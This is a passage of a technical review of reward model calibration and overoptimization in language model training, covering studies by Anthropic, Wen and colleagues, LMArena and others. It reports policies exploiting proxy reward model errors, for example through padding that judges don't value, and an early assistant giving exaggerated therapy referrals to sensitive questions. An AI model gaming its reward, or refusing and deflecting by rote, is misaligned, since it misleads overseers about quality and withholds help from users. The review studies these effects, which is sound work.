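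The researchers tested pairwise calibration by plotting accuracy against the margin on a held-out 35% of the comparisons. Preference models trained only on helpfulness comparisons closely matched the sigmoid curve that perfect calibration requires. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, meaning they ranked pairs correctly more often than their margins implied. The test responses came from the same sources as the training responses. Some were written by an assistant not yet trained with reinforcement learning, and others were the best of several samples, usually 16.

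Accuracy fell when the researchers kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and it fell further as they raised the threshold. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show some of this decline, because two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, and a small difference in score implies a confidence near 50%. The researchers suspected a shortage of training examples at high scores and concluded that calibration also got worse there, but falling accuracy alone can't establish that.

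The preference model's failures were clearer on hand-written responses. On a separate set of comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it was right 86% of the time but confidently wrong about three pairs. In each, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one was polished but misleading. One of the worse responses explained the US presidential election fluently but gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The preference model was trained only on text written by language models, so its good calibration on such text did not show that its confidence would be reliable on hand-written responses.

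To see how optimization affected the scores, the researchers then split the comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They trained policies against the first model and scored the results with the second. The two models agreed closely early in training. Later the first model gave higher scores than the second in every case, so the policies had learned to exploit errors that the second model didn't share. Larger preference models were harder to exploit. The gap between the two scores probably understates the exploitation, because both models learned from the same crowdworkers judging the same kinds of responses.

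In a more direct test, crowdworkers compared policies from different stages of training. If the preference model had stayed calibrated, a policy whose responses scored 1 point higher than another's would have won 73% of comparisons, a lead of 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess. The crowdworkers preferred the trained policies, but their ratings did not match the preference model's predictions. The researchers attributed a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the responses being scored.

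The responses had moved further on harmful requests than on ordinary ones. The policy's scores stayed within the range of the helpfulness training data on ordinary requests, but on harmful requests they reached the upper edge of the harmlessness data, where the preference model had seen few examples. Crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful response, so the data contained little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Earlier policies had learned to answer any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help. A preference model could therefore be reliable on one kind of prompt and overoptimized on another in the same training run.

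To address this, Anthropic collected comparisons of the trained policies' own responses and trained new preference models on them. These responses were harder to rank, with the updated preference model right on 67% of pairs from the trained policies, compared with 70% from best-of-N selection and 74% from the original assistant. In a controlled comparison, one policy used a preference model trained on about 44,000 original comparisons, and the other used one trained on an equally large mixture from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The researchers had expected the new data to improve calibration at high scores, but the experiment compared policies rather than calibration, so better ranking of strong responses could equally explain the result.

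### Recent results on fixed benchmarks

*Calibrated Preference Learning* covers the most reward models. It tests Bradley-Terry models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. To convert the four scores to probabilities, one exponentiates them and divides each result by the sum of the results. (The formula printed in the paper omits the exponential, without which negative scores would not give valid probabilities.) The paper pools the probabilities for all responses, sorts them into ten bins, and computes the ECE.

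Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. Calibration correlated strongly, though not perfectly, with the overall leaderboard score. The correlation was strongest for safety and for a category that tests whether responses stay on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. The researchers suggest that a small mistake in those two subjects can make an otherwise good response completely wrong, so confidence is a weaker guide to correctness there.

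Part of this correlation may be built into the metric. Suppose a reward model is so confident that it always gives one response a probability near 100% and the other three a probability near 0%. If it is right on a share a of the prompts, a quarter of its predictions are too high by 1 − a, and the other three quarters are too low by (1 − a)/3. The ECE is then

(1 − a)/2,

which is 15% at an accuracy of 70% and 10% at 80%. Among extremely confident reward models, ECE would therefore be accuracy in another form. The relationship breaks down for cautious models, since a constant score still earns an ECE of zero. The study trained no policies, and its authors leave the effects of miscalibration on language model training to future work.

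*WildReward* does include policy training. Its reward models learn from 186,000 responses in real conversations, each labelled with one of four levels of satisfaction inferred from what the user wrote next. The score is the expected level, a number between 1 and 4. Unlike in a Bradley-Terry model, the margins between scores are not log-odds, so the Platt scaling step is essential. On the test set, about half the pairs had a margin above 0.2, and the reward model ranked 87% of those correctly. If margins were treated as log-odds, a margin of 0.2 would imply only 55% accuracy, and the largest possible margin, 3, would imply about 95%.

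After this step, WildReward's ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an established reward model. The test pairs came from RM-Bench Normal, the middle difficulty level of a benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Since the fit and the test used the same benchmark, the result shows that WildReward's margins can be converted into accurate probabilities when labelled pairs of the same kind are available. The same two constants might produce a much larger error on a different policy's responses.

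The researchers then used both reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. During training, the Llama model generated eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the training pair. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward and to 60.4 with ArmoRM. Training with WildReward reached only 58.6 when the model generated its responses in advance, four per prompt. The researchers suspect that as the model changed during training, these fixed responses no longer resembled the ones it would generate.

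Better calibrated margins cannot explain WildReward's advantage over ArmoRM, because this form of DPO, like best-of-N, uses only the order of the scores. WildReward also ranked responses more accurately, at 78.4% on the calibration benchmark against ArmoRM's 71.5%. The researchers avoided reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute and is hard to stabilize, and reported benchmark results rather than a curve of gold reward against optimization. The experiment therefore shows that WildReward is useful for training, but not how it performs under heavier optimization.

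*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a larger improvement in calibration. Its reward model is a language model prompted to rate a response from 1 to 9. The probabilities it gives the nine digits form a distribution over ratings, and the mean of that distribution is the score. Training maximizes the probability that a rating drawn from the chosen response's distribution exceeds one drawn from the rejected response's. A second version also learns from labels of absolute quality, which push bad responses toward ratings of 1 to 3, normal ones toward 4 to 6 and good ones toward 7 to 9.

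The researchers measured calibration on the first RewardBench by grouping the ratings into these three tiers. The ECE was 26.72% for the baseline, 10.62% for the first version and 5.18% for the second. Accuracy at assigning tiers rose from 69.56% to 81.04% and then 90.90%. The baseline is listed only as Qwen-2.5-32B, the general-purpose language model on which the other two were built, so the comparison does not show an improvement over an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. GPT-4o helped label both the second version's training data and the test responses, so some of the gain may reflect closer agreement with GPT-4o.

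Better tier calibration did not always come with better ranking. On RewardBench's usual task of choosing between two responses, the first version scored 91.3% and the second 88.9%. On another benchmark, with 32 responses per prompt and objectively correct answers, the second version scored higher, at 67.3% compared with 66.1%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports only benchmark results like these and trains no policy, so it remains unknown which version would better withstand optimization.

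### The same reward model with different generators

Process reward models score each step of a solution. Developers often read the score as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. That probability depends on which language model writes the remaining steps, but the reward model's only input is the question and the steps so far. The same steps therefore get the same score whether a strong or a weak language model continues them, and that score cannot be the right probability for both.

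Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured how large this problem is. They had six language models write eight solutions to each math problem. The model that wrote a solution then wrote eight continuations from each of its intermediate steps, and the share that reached the correct answer served as the true probability of success. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open process reward model, before and after a correction. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME is a set of 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations. "Solved" is the share of problems a language model solves in one attempt.

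| Generator | MATH500 solved | ECE before | ECE after | AIME solved | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 27.9% | 9.4% | 0.4% | 23.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 23.7% | 15.2% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 13.1% | 9.1% | 7.8% | 47.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 15.5% | 14.1% | 9.3% | 40.1% | 8.7% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 11.0% | 8.6% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 6.9% |
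| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 9.8% | 8.6% | 8.9% | 35.5% | 9.8% |

On MATH500, the reward model was least calibrated with the weakest generators, and most of the error was overestimation. Five of the six generators had a much higher ECE on the harder problems. Park and colleagues conclude that weaker generators and harder problems both make the overestimation worse, but on AIME the pattern across generators reverses, and the generator that solved the most problems had the largest error, 50.8%. The two R1 models, trained to imitate a strong reasoning model, may write steps that look convincing even when the answer is wrong, whereas the smallest Llama model's mistakes are probably easier to spot. If so, a generator will become more overrated if it improves faster at writing plausible steps than at solving problems, and optimizing a policy against a reward model encourages this uneven improvement.

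The correction fine-tunes the reward model on the observed success rates of a generator's solutions to 500 other problems. A new output layer predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the probability of success for each step. The training loss for the 10th percentile penalizes overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates, so that output is a conservative estimate. The table uses the 50th percentile as the corrected score.

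Fine-tuning worked better than temperature scaling, isotonic regression or histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average success rate of its bin. These three methods apply the same correction to every response with a given score, and they often failed on AIME. Fine-tuning can correct the same score differently depending on the type of question or the point in the solution. Of two other process reward models, one showed a similar pattern to Qwen's. The other, trained to be more robust on intermediate steps, was already fairly well calibrated.

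The corrected figures hide some remaining problems. Llama-3.2-1B solves so few AIME problems that a reward model could reach an ECE of about 0.4% by always predicting failure. Park and colleagues also report a calibration error that weights every bin equally, however few predictions it contains. For Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, the correction reduced ordinary ECE from 28.4% to 7.8%, but reduced the equally weighted error only from 45.8% to 39.9%. It evidently fixed the most common scores and left large errors in rarer ones. When a generator usually fails, the rare scores are probably the high ones, which optimization selects.

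Park and colleagues used the corrected scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one correct solution is

N = log(0.01) / log(1 − p).

The rule sets 7 attempts when the estimated chance of success is 50% and 44 when it is 10%. The uncorrected reward model, given only the question, overestimated the chance of success so much that the rule set an average of about one attempt on MATH500. Accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B was then 22.8%, no better than a single attempt, compared with 47.6% for ordinary best-of-64. With the conservative corrected estimate, accuracy was 46.2%, using 64% of the samples that best-of-64 uses. On the 60 AIME problems, the rule did better than best-of-64 for some generators and worse for others.

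Calibration mattered here because the rule used a score as a probability. Once the solutions were written, Park and colleagues went back to the original scores to choose among them, since choosing requires only a ranking. They didn't train a policy against either the original or the corrected reward model, so the experiment doesn't test whether the correction makes the reward model harder to exploit.

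### Calibration after the policy changes

With its weights fixed, the reward model's ECE in this experiment ranged from 9.8% to 50.8%, depending on which generator produced the solutions and how hard the problems were. Calibration therefore depends on the distribution of responses as well as on the reward model. Each training update changes the policy that generates the responses, so calibration measured before training describes a distribution that training will replace.

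Measuring calibration again on the optimized policy's responses helps only if the test pairs some of them with responses from earlier in training. Suppose the policy learns a style of padding that adds 3 points to the reward model's score for every response but that judges don't value at all. If both responses in a test pair come from the optimized policy, the 3 points cancel and pairwise calibration looks as good as before. If an optimized response is paired with an equally good one from the starting policy, the reward model predicts that judges will prefer the optimized one 95% of the time, but they prefer it only 50% of the time. Anthropic's comparisons between stages of training could detect this kind of error, but a fixed benchmark cannot because it contains no responses from the optimized policy.

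## Studies that test whether calibration metrics predict policy outcomes

Calibration measured before policy training would still be useful if it predicted which reward models produce good policies. Testing this requires a set of reward models, a calibration measurement for each, and a policy optimized against each. Optimizing that many policies takes a lot of compute, so few researchers have tried. Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test.

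### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on about 105,000 comparisons from public datasets, with different shares of the labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations of gold and proxy. The reward models and the policy all started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. The researchers optimized the policy by best-of-N, with 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 prompts, and separately by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with no KL penalty.

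They measured the outcome as the share of the possible improvement that the proxy delivered:

(G_proxy − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start)

G_start is the gold reward of the starting policy, and the other two terms are the gold rewards after optimizing against the proxy and against the gold model itself. If these are 2, 5 and 6, the ratio is 0.75, meaning that optimizing against the proxy produced three quarters of the improvement that optimizing against the gold model did. The paper calls this the normalised drop ratio and uses it to estimate policy regret, although the ratio rises as the policy improves. It is 1 when the proxy works as well as the gold model, and negative when optimizing against the proxy makes the policy worse than it was at the start. A useful accuracy metric should therefore correlate positively with the ratio. ECE measures error, so its correlation should be clearly negative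 if better calibration goes with better policies.

For the main comparison of metrics, the researchers took five responses per prompt and formed every possible pair. For ECE, they counted a pair as correct if the proxy and the gold model ranked it the same way. The table gives Spearman correlations with the outcome. These range from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| Metric | Best-of-N | PPO |
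|---|---|---|
| Rank accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Rank accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Gold reward of the proxy's favorite among five | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Chatterjee's ξ, another measure of rank agreement | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| ECE | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Every ranking metric in the comparison scored between 0.63 and 0.69, so the choice among them hardly matters. ECE scored much lower, with both values close to zero. Taken literally, its positive sign means that reward models with larger calibration errors led to slightly better policies. The paper does not state whether the sign was reversed first, but with values this small, the answer makes little practical difference.

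ECE was also a poor way to choose a reward model. Wen and colleagues took the reward model that each metric rated best and recorded the reciprocal of the resulting policy's true rank, which is 1 for the best policy, 1/2 for the second best and so on. The average for best-of-N was 0.65 with accuracy and 0.36 with ECE, compared with an expected 0.31 from picking one of nine models at random.

### Why ECE predicted so little

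ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but ignores its direction. In this experiment, that could make a good proxy look worse than a bad one. Suppose 15% of the training labels are wrong for both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy's training loss is then lowest at 85% confidence, even for pairs with an obvious winner. But if both models have learned the same underlying pattern, they could agree on 95% of such pairs. The proxy would then be underconfident by ten percentage points, for an ECE of 0.10. A worse proxy that has the same confidence but agrees with the gold model on only 85% of the pairs would have an ECE of zero.

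This can happen because the test uses only the gold model's ranking. The gold model's margins may imply 85% confidence, but the test counts its preferred response as correct. If human judges disagreed with that preference 15% of the time, their labels would produce a different ECE for the same proxy. The weak correlation therefore partly reflects how this experiment defines the correct answer, and could differ with human labels.

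The size of the margins also had almost no way to affect the policy in this experiment. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and without a KL penalty, PPO has no other term to balance against the scores. A reward model could therefore be badly overconfident with little or no effect on the policy. Wen and colleagues repeated the PPO runs with KL penalties, where the scale of the scores matters more, but reported only the correlation with accuracy, not with ECE. The correlation with accuracy rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.10.

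The ECE result also comes entirely from ten reward models that differed only in how many of their labels were flipped. Random flips make a reward model less accurate and less confident, but they don't teach it to favor long answers or a confident tone. Reward models in practice differ in their size, data and biases, and some become overconfident from too much training. Wen and colleagues built two more collections, one with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and one with different amounts of training data, but tested only accuracy on them. They also used a range of public reward models to pick the best of 32 responses to questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. Higher accuracy generally went with higher benchmark scores, with considerable scatter.

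### What accuracy missed

Accuracy was a much better predictor but left a lot unexplained. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, gold reward hardly fell as best-of-N optimization increased. When the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Wen and colleagues had calculated how accuracy should relate to overoptimization in the Gaussian model of gold reward plus noise. Several combinations of proxy and gold model were far from the predicted curve, so the errors must have had a structure this model doesn't capture.

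The design also limits what accuracy can predict, because accuracy is the same whichever model is gold. If models A and B rank 80% of pairs the same way, accuracy is 80% whether A or B is gold. The policy outcomes did depend on which model was gold, so no metric that treats the two models interchangeably could have predicted both outcomes correctly.

Wen and colleagues also tested which responses make accuracy most informative. They ranked responses by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy on pairs of high- and middle-ranked responses best predicted PPO outcomes. For best-of-N, pairs of middle- and low-ranked responses were the most useful. They suggest that PPO optimizes harder and so depends more on how the proxy scores very good responses.

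The best-of-N result is surprising because a best-of-1,280 winner almost always comes from the top 1% of proxy scores. One possible reason is that random label flips cause similar errors at every level of quality. The top of the ranking would then have no distinctive errors, and pairs of middling quality would give a steadier estimate of the overall noise. If so, this collection of reward models was poorly suited to testing whether calibration in the tail matters.

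Sampling the test responses from the policy's own starting model did not consistently improve the correlation with policy outcomes. For PPO, the correlation rose from 0.61 on the benchmark's original responses to 0.65 on the sampled ones, but for best-of-N it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Matching the subject of the prompts helped more for best-of-N than for PPO. Accuracy on math prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N outcomes in math, but only 0.15 with PPO outcomes. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so a flaw in how the reward model scores chat or code can affect how the policy answers math questions.

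### Human votes on nine trained policies

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* replaced the gold model with people. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. In 2024 its researchers introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and checked which of the benchmark's metrics predicted the quality of trained policies.

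Nine popular, high-scoring reward models each scored the same 128,000 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the top-scored response became the preferred example and one of the others became the rejected example. DPO training on these pairs produced nine policies, which differed only in the reward model whose scores determined the pairs. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons among these policies and three unmodified Llama models.

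| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Brier score | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.07 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.10 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.20 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.20 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.10 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.11 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.07 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.20 | 1173 |
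| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.14 | 1172 |

The unmodified Llama model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. Arena scores work like chess ratings, and a 44-point lead means the best policy would beat the worst about 56% of the time.

Accuracy was the best predictor. Its Pearson correlation with the Arena scores, calculated from the table, is 0.71. The Brier score's correlation is practically zero (−0.06), though it has the expected negative sign, since lower Brier scores are better.

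This does not show that pairwise calibration is useless, because PPE's Brier score measures how well a reward model ranks whole language models. The benchmark contains human votes on responses from 20 language models. A reward model's scores over many prompts imply a probability that one of these models is better than another, and the Brier score compares that probability with the ranking from human votes. Errors on single responses can average out. Skywork-Gemma-27B was the least accurate of the nine reward models on individual pairs but tied for the best Brier score. That would suit a developer who wants to rank language models, but in training the reward model has to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the policy trained with Skywork-Gemma-27B finished near the bottom.

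LMArena also found that a reward model's weakest categories were more informative than its average. The researchers put the scores for hard prompts, math, code and other categories on a common scale, then took a low quantile of each model's category scores instead of the mean. With this measure, the correlation between accuracy and the Arena scores peaked at 0.80. They attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. That is plausible, but 0.80 is the highest of many correlations computed on nine policies, so it is likely to be partly luck.

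The training method limits what the experiment can show about overoptimization. Every response that the reward models scored came from the original Llama model, so training could not reward a policy for developing a new kind of response that a reward model overrated. LMArena acknowledges this limitation and suggests that the PPE metrics designed to detect a decline as more responses are sampled may be more useful to developers whose training methods carry a higher risk of overoptimization.

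### Calibration among the top-scoring responses

PPE also contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses, from four language models. Gui and colleagues used this part to test tail calibration. For each of the 65 pairings of 13 reward models with five tasks, they calculated tail excess, which is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses minus the share among all 32. It was negative in six pairings, all involving MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems.

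| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

In four of the six cases, not using the reward model worked best. Only Eurus-7B met the study's strict definition of overoptimization, with a statistically supported rise and then fall in quality. The others either lowered quality from the second sample onward or had results too uncertain to classify.

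The incorrect programs among the top-scoring responses were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs. They were more likely to include a description of the function and some text outside the code, and less likely to contain examples or tests. The reward models may have been responding to these differences, but the researchers did not alter the features to see whether the scores changed.

Gui and colleagues used tail excess to decide whether to cap N. They split each task's prompts in half. If tail excess was negative on one half, they capped N at the value between 1 and 32 that had worked best there. Otherwise they left N at 32. They then measured how much the cap improved correctness on the other half. Repeating this with the halves swapped gave 130 tests, of which nine showed a clear benefit from a cap.

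The table compares three ways of predicting those nine. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen test where a cap helped gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen one where it didn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. Average precision puts more weight on the tests rated riskiest, and random guessing gives about 0.07.

| Predictor | AUC (95% interval) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 (0.954–0.998) | 0.825 |
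| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 (0.927–0.995) | 0.747 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 (0.133–0.589) | 0.057 |

Tail excess was an excellent predictor, but rank accuracy was almost as good. Of the 1,089 possible pairs of one of the nine positive tests and one of the 121 others, tail excess put about 19 in the wrong order and rank accuracy about 30. The 95% interval for the difference in AUC includes zero. When Gui and colleagues calculated tail excess from the top two responses instead of the top four, its AUC was 0.972, the same as rank accuracy's.

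None of the failing reward models in the table ranked more than 54% of program pairs correctly, and four did worse than chance, so an ordinary accuracy test would have flagged them. In theory, a reward model can have high accuracy and a bad tail, and the study's simulations produced such cases, but this collection of reward models contained no clear example.

The high AUC is also partly expected, because tail excess directly measures how often high-scoring responses are correct, and best-of-N returns high-scoring responses. The test shows that the measurement carries over from one half of the prompts to the other, with the same task, reward model and four generators. Over all 130 tests, the size of the gain from a cap had a Spearman correlation of only 0.25 with tail excess and 0.26 with rank accuracy. Both metrics identify the few serious failures but are poor predictors of the differences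 among the rest.

Developers would like a warning sign that needs no labels, but the spread of the highest scores did not work as one because it uses no information about correctness. A wide spread might mean that some responses are unusually good or that the reward model has made some unusually large errors.

The caps helped where the reward model was bad. In the six failing combinations, they raised correctness by an average of 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. A softer selection rule, which picks at random but favors higher-ranked responses, gained the same 9.2 points. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.9 points for the caps and 0.7 for the softer rule.

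### The same reward model with different policies

Tail excess, like ECE, also depended on which model generated the responses. On MBPP+, Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +13.0 points for responses from a Llama 3 model and −12.7 points for responses from Claude 3 Haiku. Correctness fell from its peak to N = 32 by 1.1 points with the Llama responses and by 17.8 points with the Claude responses. The other five failing reward models also had positive tail excess for some generators and negative tail excess for others.

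A reward model with a bad tail in best-of-N can still produce a good policy after training. InternLM2-7B caused the largest loss in code selection, 17.1 points, yet the policy trained on its choices came third of nine in LMArena's human vote. The results are compatible because Chatbot Arena users ask about many things besides code and the two studies optimized in different ways. A developer who rejected InternLM2-7B because of its bad tail on code would have lost one of the better reward models for general chat.

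### A failure that depended on the format

Gui and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they kept the answers fixed and changed only the reward model's input. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH and 1,319 school problems from GSM8K. Four reward models then scored every answer with and without the question. Only one of the 16 combinations of dataset, reward model and input had a statistically supported decline.

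The exception was an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Tulu 3 project, which scored MATH answers without the questions. Correctness peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 percentage points by N = 256. With the questions included, correctness peaked at N = 64 and did not clearly decline afterwards. Tail excess in the top 1% of responses went from +5.4 points to −3.1.

The obvious explanation is that a reward model can't evaluate an answer without the question. The study tested this by scoring the same answers twice more, once with a placeholder in place of the question and once with a question that belonged to a different answer.

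| What the Tulu reward model saw | Rank accuracy | Top 1% tail excess (points) | Best N | Later loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Placeholder and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Answer alone | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |

Only the last loss is distinguishable from zero. The placeholder contained no information about the problem, yet the reward model still ranked almost 70% of pairs correctly and its tail remained healthy. The format probably explains the difference, because the answer-only condition presented the answer as a user message, whereas the reward model had learned to score assistant replies. A small mistake in formatting the input could therefore cause overoptimization in a reward model that otherwise works well.

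Tail excess identified the condition that failed, which rank accuracy alone would not have done. Supplying the wrong question lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the question, but only removal made tail excess negative and produced a clear decline. On GSM8K, the Tulu model's accuracy without questions was even lower, at 56.9%, again with no supported decline. Because this is a single failure, it shows that the two metrics can diverge in a real reward model, but not how often they do.

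Some of the loss may also come from how the experiment graded answers. The grader looked for a final answer in a marked box. When the question was left out, the top-scoring answers were 2.6 percentage points less likely than the others to contain such a box, so the reward model may have given high scores to some mathematically sound answers that the grader could not read.

### Calibration measured during training

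Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration on the policy's own responses during training. They work at FuturixAI, which built the reward model they tested. That model reads a math problem and an answer and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. They compared it with an ordinary 27-billion-parameter language model of the same origin, using the probability that model gave to the option "correct". Both models received the same prompt and the same two-constant Platt correction, fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models.

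Both models had been corrected on the same data, but their calibration differed once training began. Over 25,600 responses, the FuturixAI model had an ECE of 0.074 and the ordinary model had an ECE of 0.141. A correction that works on a fixed set of responses can evidently remain much more effective during training for one reward model than for another with nearly the same knowledge.

Training with the better-calibrated reward raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points. These comparisons show that the reward was useful, but they don't isolate the effect of calibration. The evidence is weaker in the more relevant comparison, with the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Agnihotri and Kapoor predicted that their reward would produce the better policy and that rewards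 for partly correct solutions would help on hard problems. They rate this combined hypothesis as only partly supported.

Even a clear win would have been hard to interpret, because the FuturixAI model also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often at every difficulty level. Training lasted just 100 steps, and neither policy quality nor the reward's reliability showed signs of breaking down. Longer training might have shown a difference between the two rewards.

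In another run, the policy trained only on problems that the original model usually failed. The reward became overconfident on these problems, with an average score of 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. Despite this 11-point overestimate, the policy's accuracy on MATH500 rose by 1.9 points to 74.1%. Accuracy was 75.3% with rewards from the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

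### Benchmark accuracy as a predictor

The 2025 paper that introduced RewardBench 2 compared benchmark accuracy with results from both best-of-N and PPO, and reported a high correlation with later performance. *RewardEval*, which appears to be a later version of the same work, also reports this correlation. Both use new prompts written by people instead of prompts from the tests that later measure the policy. Sharing prompts between the benchmark and those tests could easily inflate the correlation.

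Other results are less encouraging. *PEBS* (2026), a paper about correcting for differences between human raters, cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues with Kendall rank correlations of only 0.08 to 0.31 between reward model metrics and later results. At those correlations, a metric puts two reward models in the right order 54% to 66% of the time.

Much of this disagreement could come from differences in which reward models each study tested. A benchmark can easily separate very weak reward models from very strong ones, so a collection that includes both will show a high correlation. The same benchmark may predict little among models that are all fairly good. LMArena deliberately chose strong reward models that would be hard to tell apart, and developers usually have to choose among similar models.

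### How much a few reward models can show

With nine reward models, chance can produce large correlations. In LMArena's experiment, the correlation for accuracy was 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.93. The correlation for the Brier score was −0.06, with an interval from −0.70 to 0.63, so better Brier scores could go with much better or much worse policies. Leaving out the two Athene models, which come from one developer, lowers the correlation for accuracy to 0.28 and raises the one for the Brier score to 0.51, meaning that worse Brier scores went with better policies.

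The 90 combinations tested by Wen and colleagues come from only ten reward models, each of which appears in 18 combinations, so they are not 90 independent data points. The paper's margins of error, about 0.02 for ECE, account for variation in the test responses but not in the choice of reward models. PPO adds further randomness. For what seems to be the same setup, the paper reports a correlation with accuracy of 0.61 in one place and 0.48 in another.

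Detecting a modest relationship reliably would take many more policies. For a true correlation of 0.3, an 80% chance of detection requires about 85 independent reward models. Best-of-N experiments on that scale are feasible because every reward model can score the same pool of responses, whereas reinforcement learning requires a separate training run for each.

Calibration and ranking quality tend to improve together, as *Calibrated Preference Learning* found among the models on RewardBench 2, and a larger sample would not remove this confound. Suppose ECE correlates at −0.7 with accuracy, and accuracy correlates at 0.7 with policy quality. ECE would then correlate at −0.49 with policy quality even if calibration had no effect of its own. A developer could still use ECE as a rough indicator of policy quality.

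Although small, the study by Wen and colleagues is enough to reject the idea that low ECE reliably identifies good reward models, because ECE failed to do so in a setting where simple accuracy worked. The study doesn't rule out that ECE is informative under a KL penalty, or among reward models whose main fault is overconfidence. Testing these possibilities requires reward models that rank responses equally well but differ in calibration, and a training method in which the size of the scores can affect the policy.

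## Overoptimization curves under different reward modeling choices

We can also look for an effect of calibration by changing one feature of the reward model and tracking gold reward as optimization increases. Researchers have varied the reward model's size, the amount and noisiness of its training data, and the number of reward models used together. Few of them measured calibration, but we can often tell from what they changed whether better calibration could explain the result.

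### The original scaling laws

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons from the gold model. Then they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N and, separately, PPO without a KL penalty. Two simple formulas described the resulting gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average:

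best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance, and α and β are constants fitted to each curve. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. A higher α makes gold reward rise faster at first, and a higher β makes it turn down sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

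Take α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 as an invented example for best-of-N. The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β) = 2. The peak is therefore at a KL distance of 4, or about N = 147, and its height is α²/(4β) = 0.8. (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the peak score, but that is the peak's position.)

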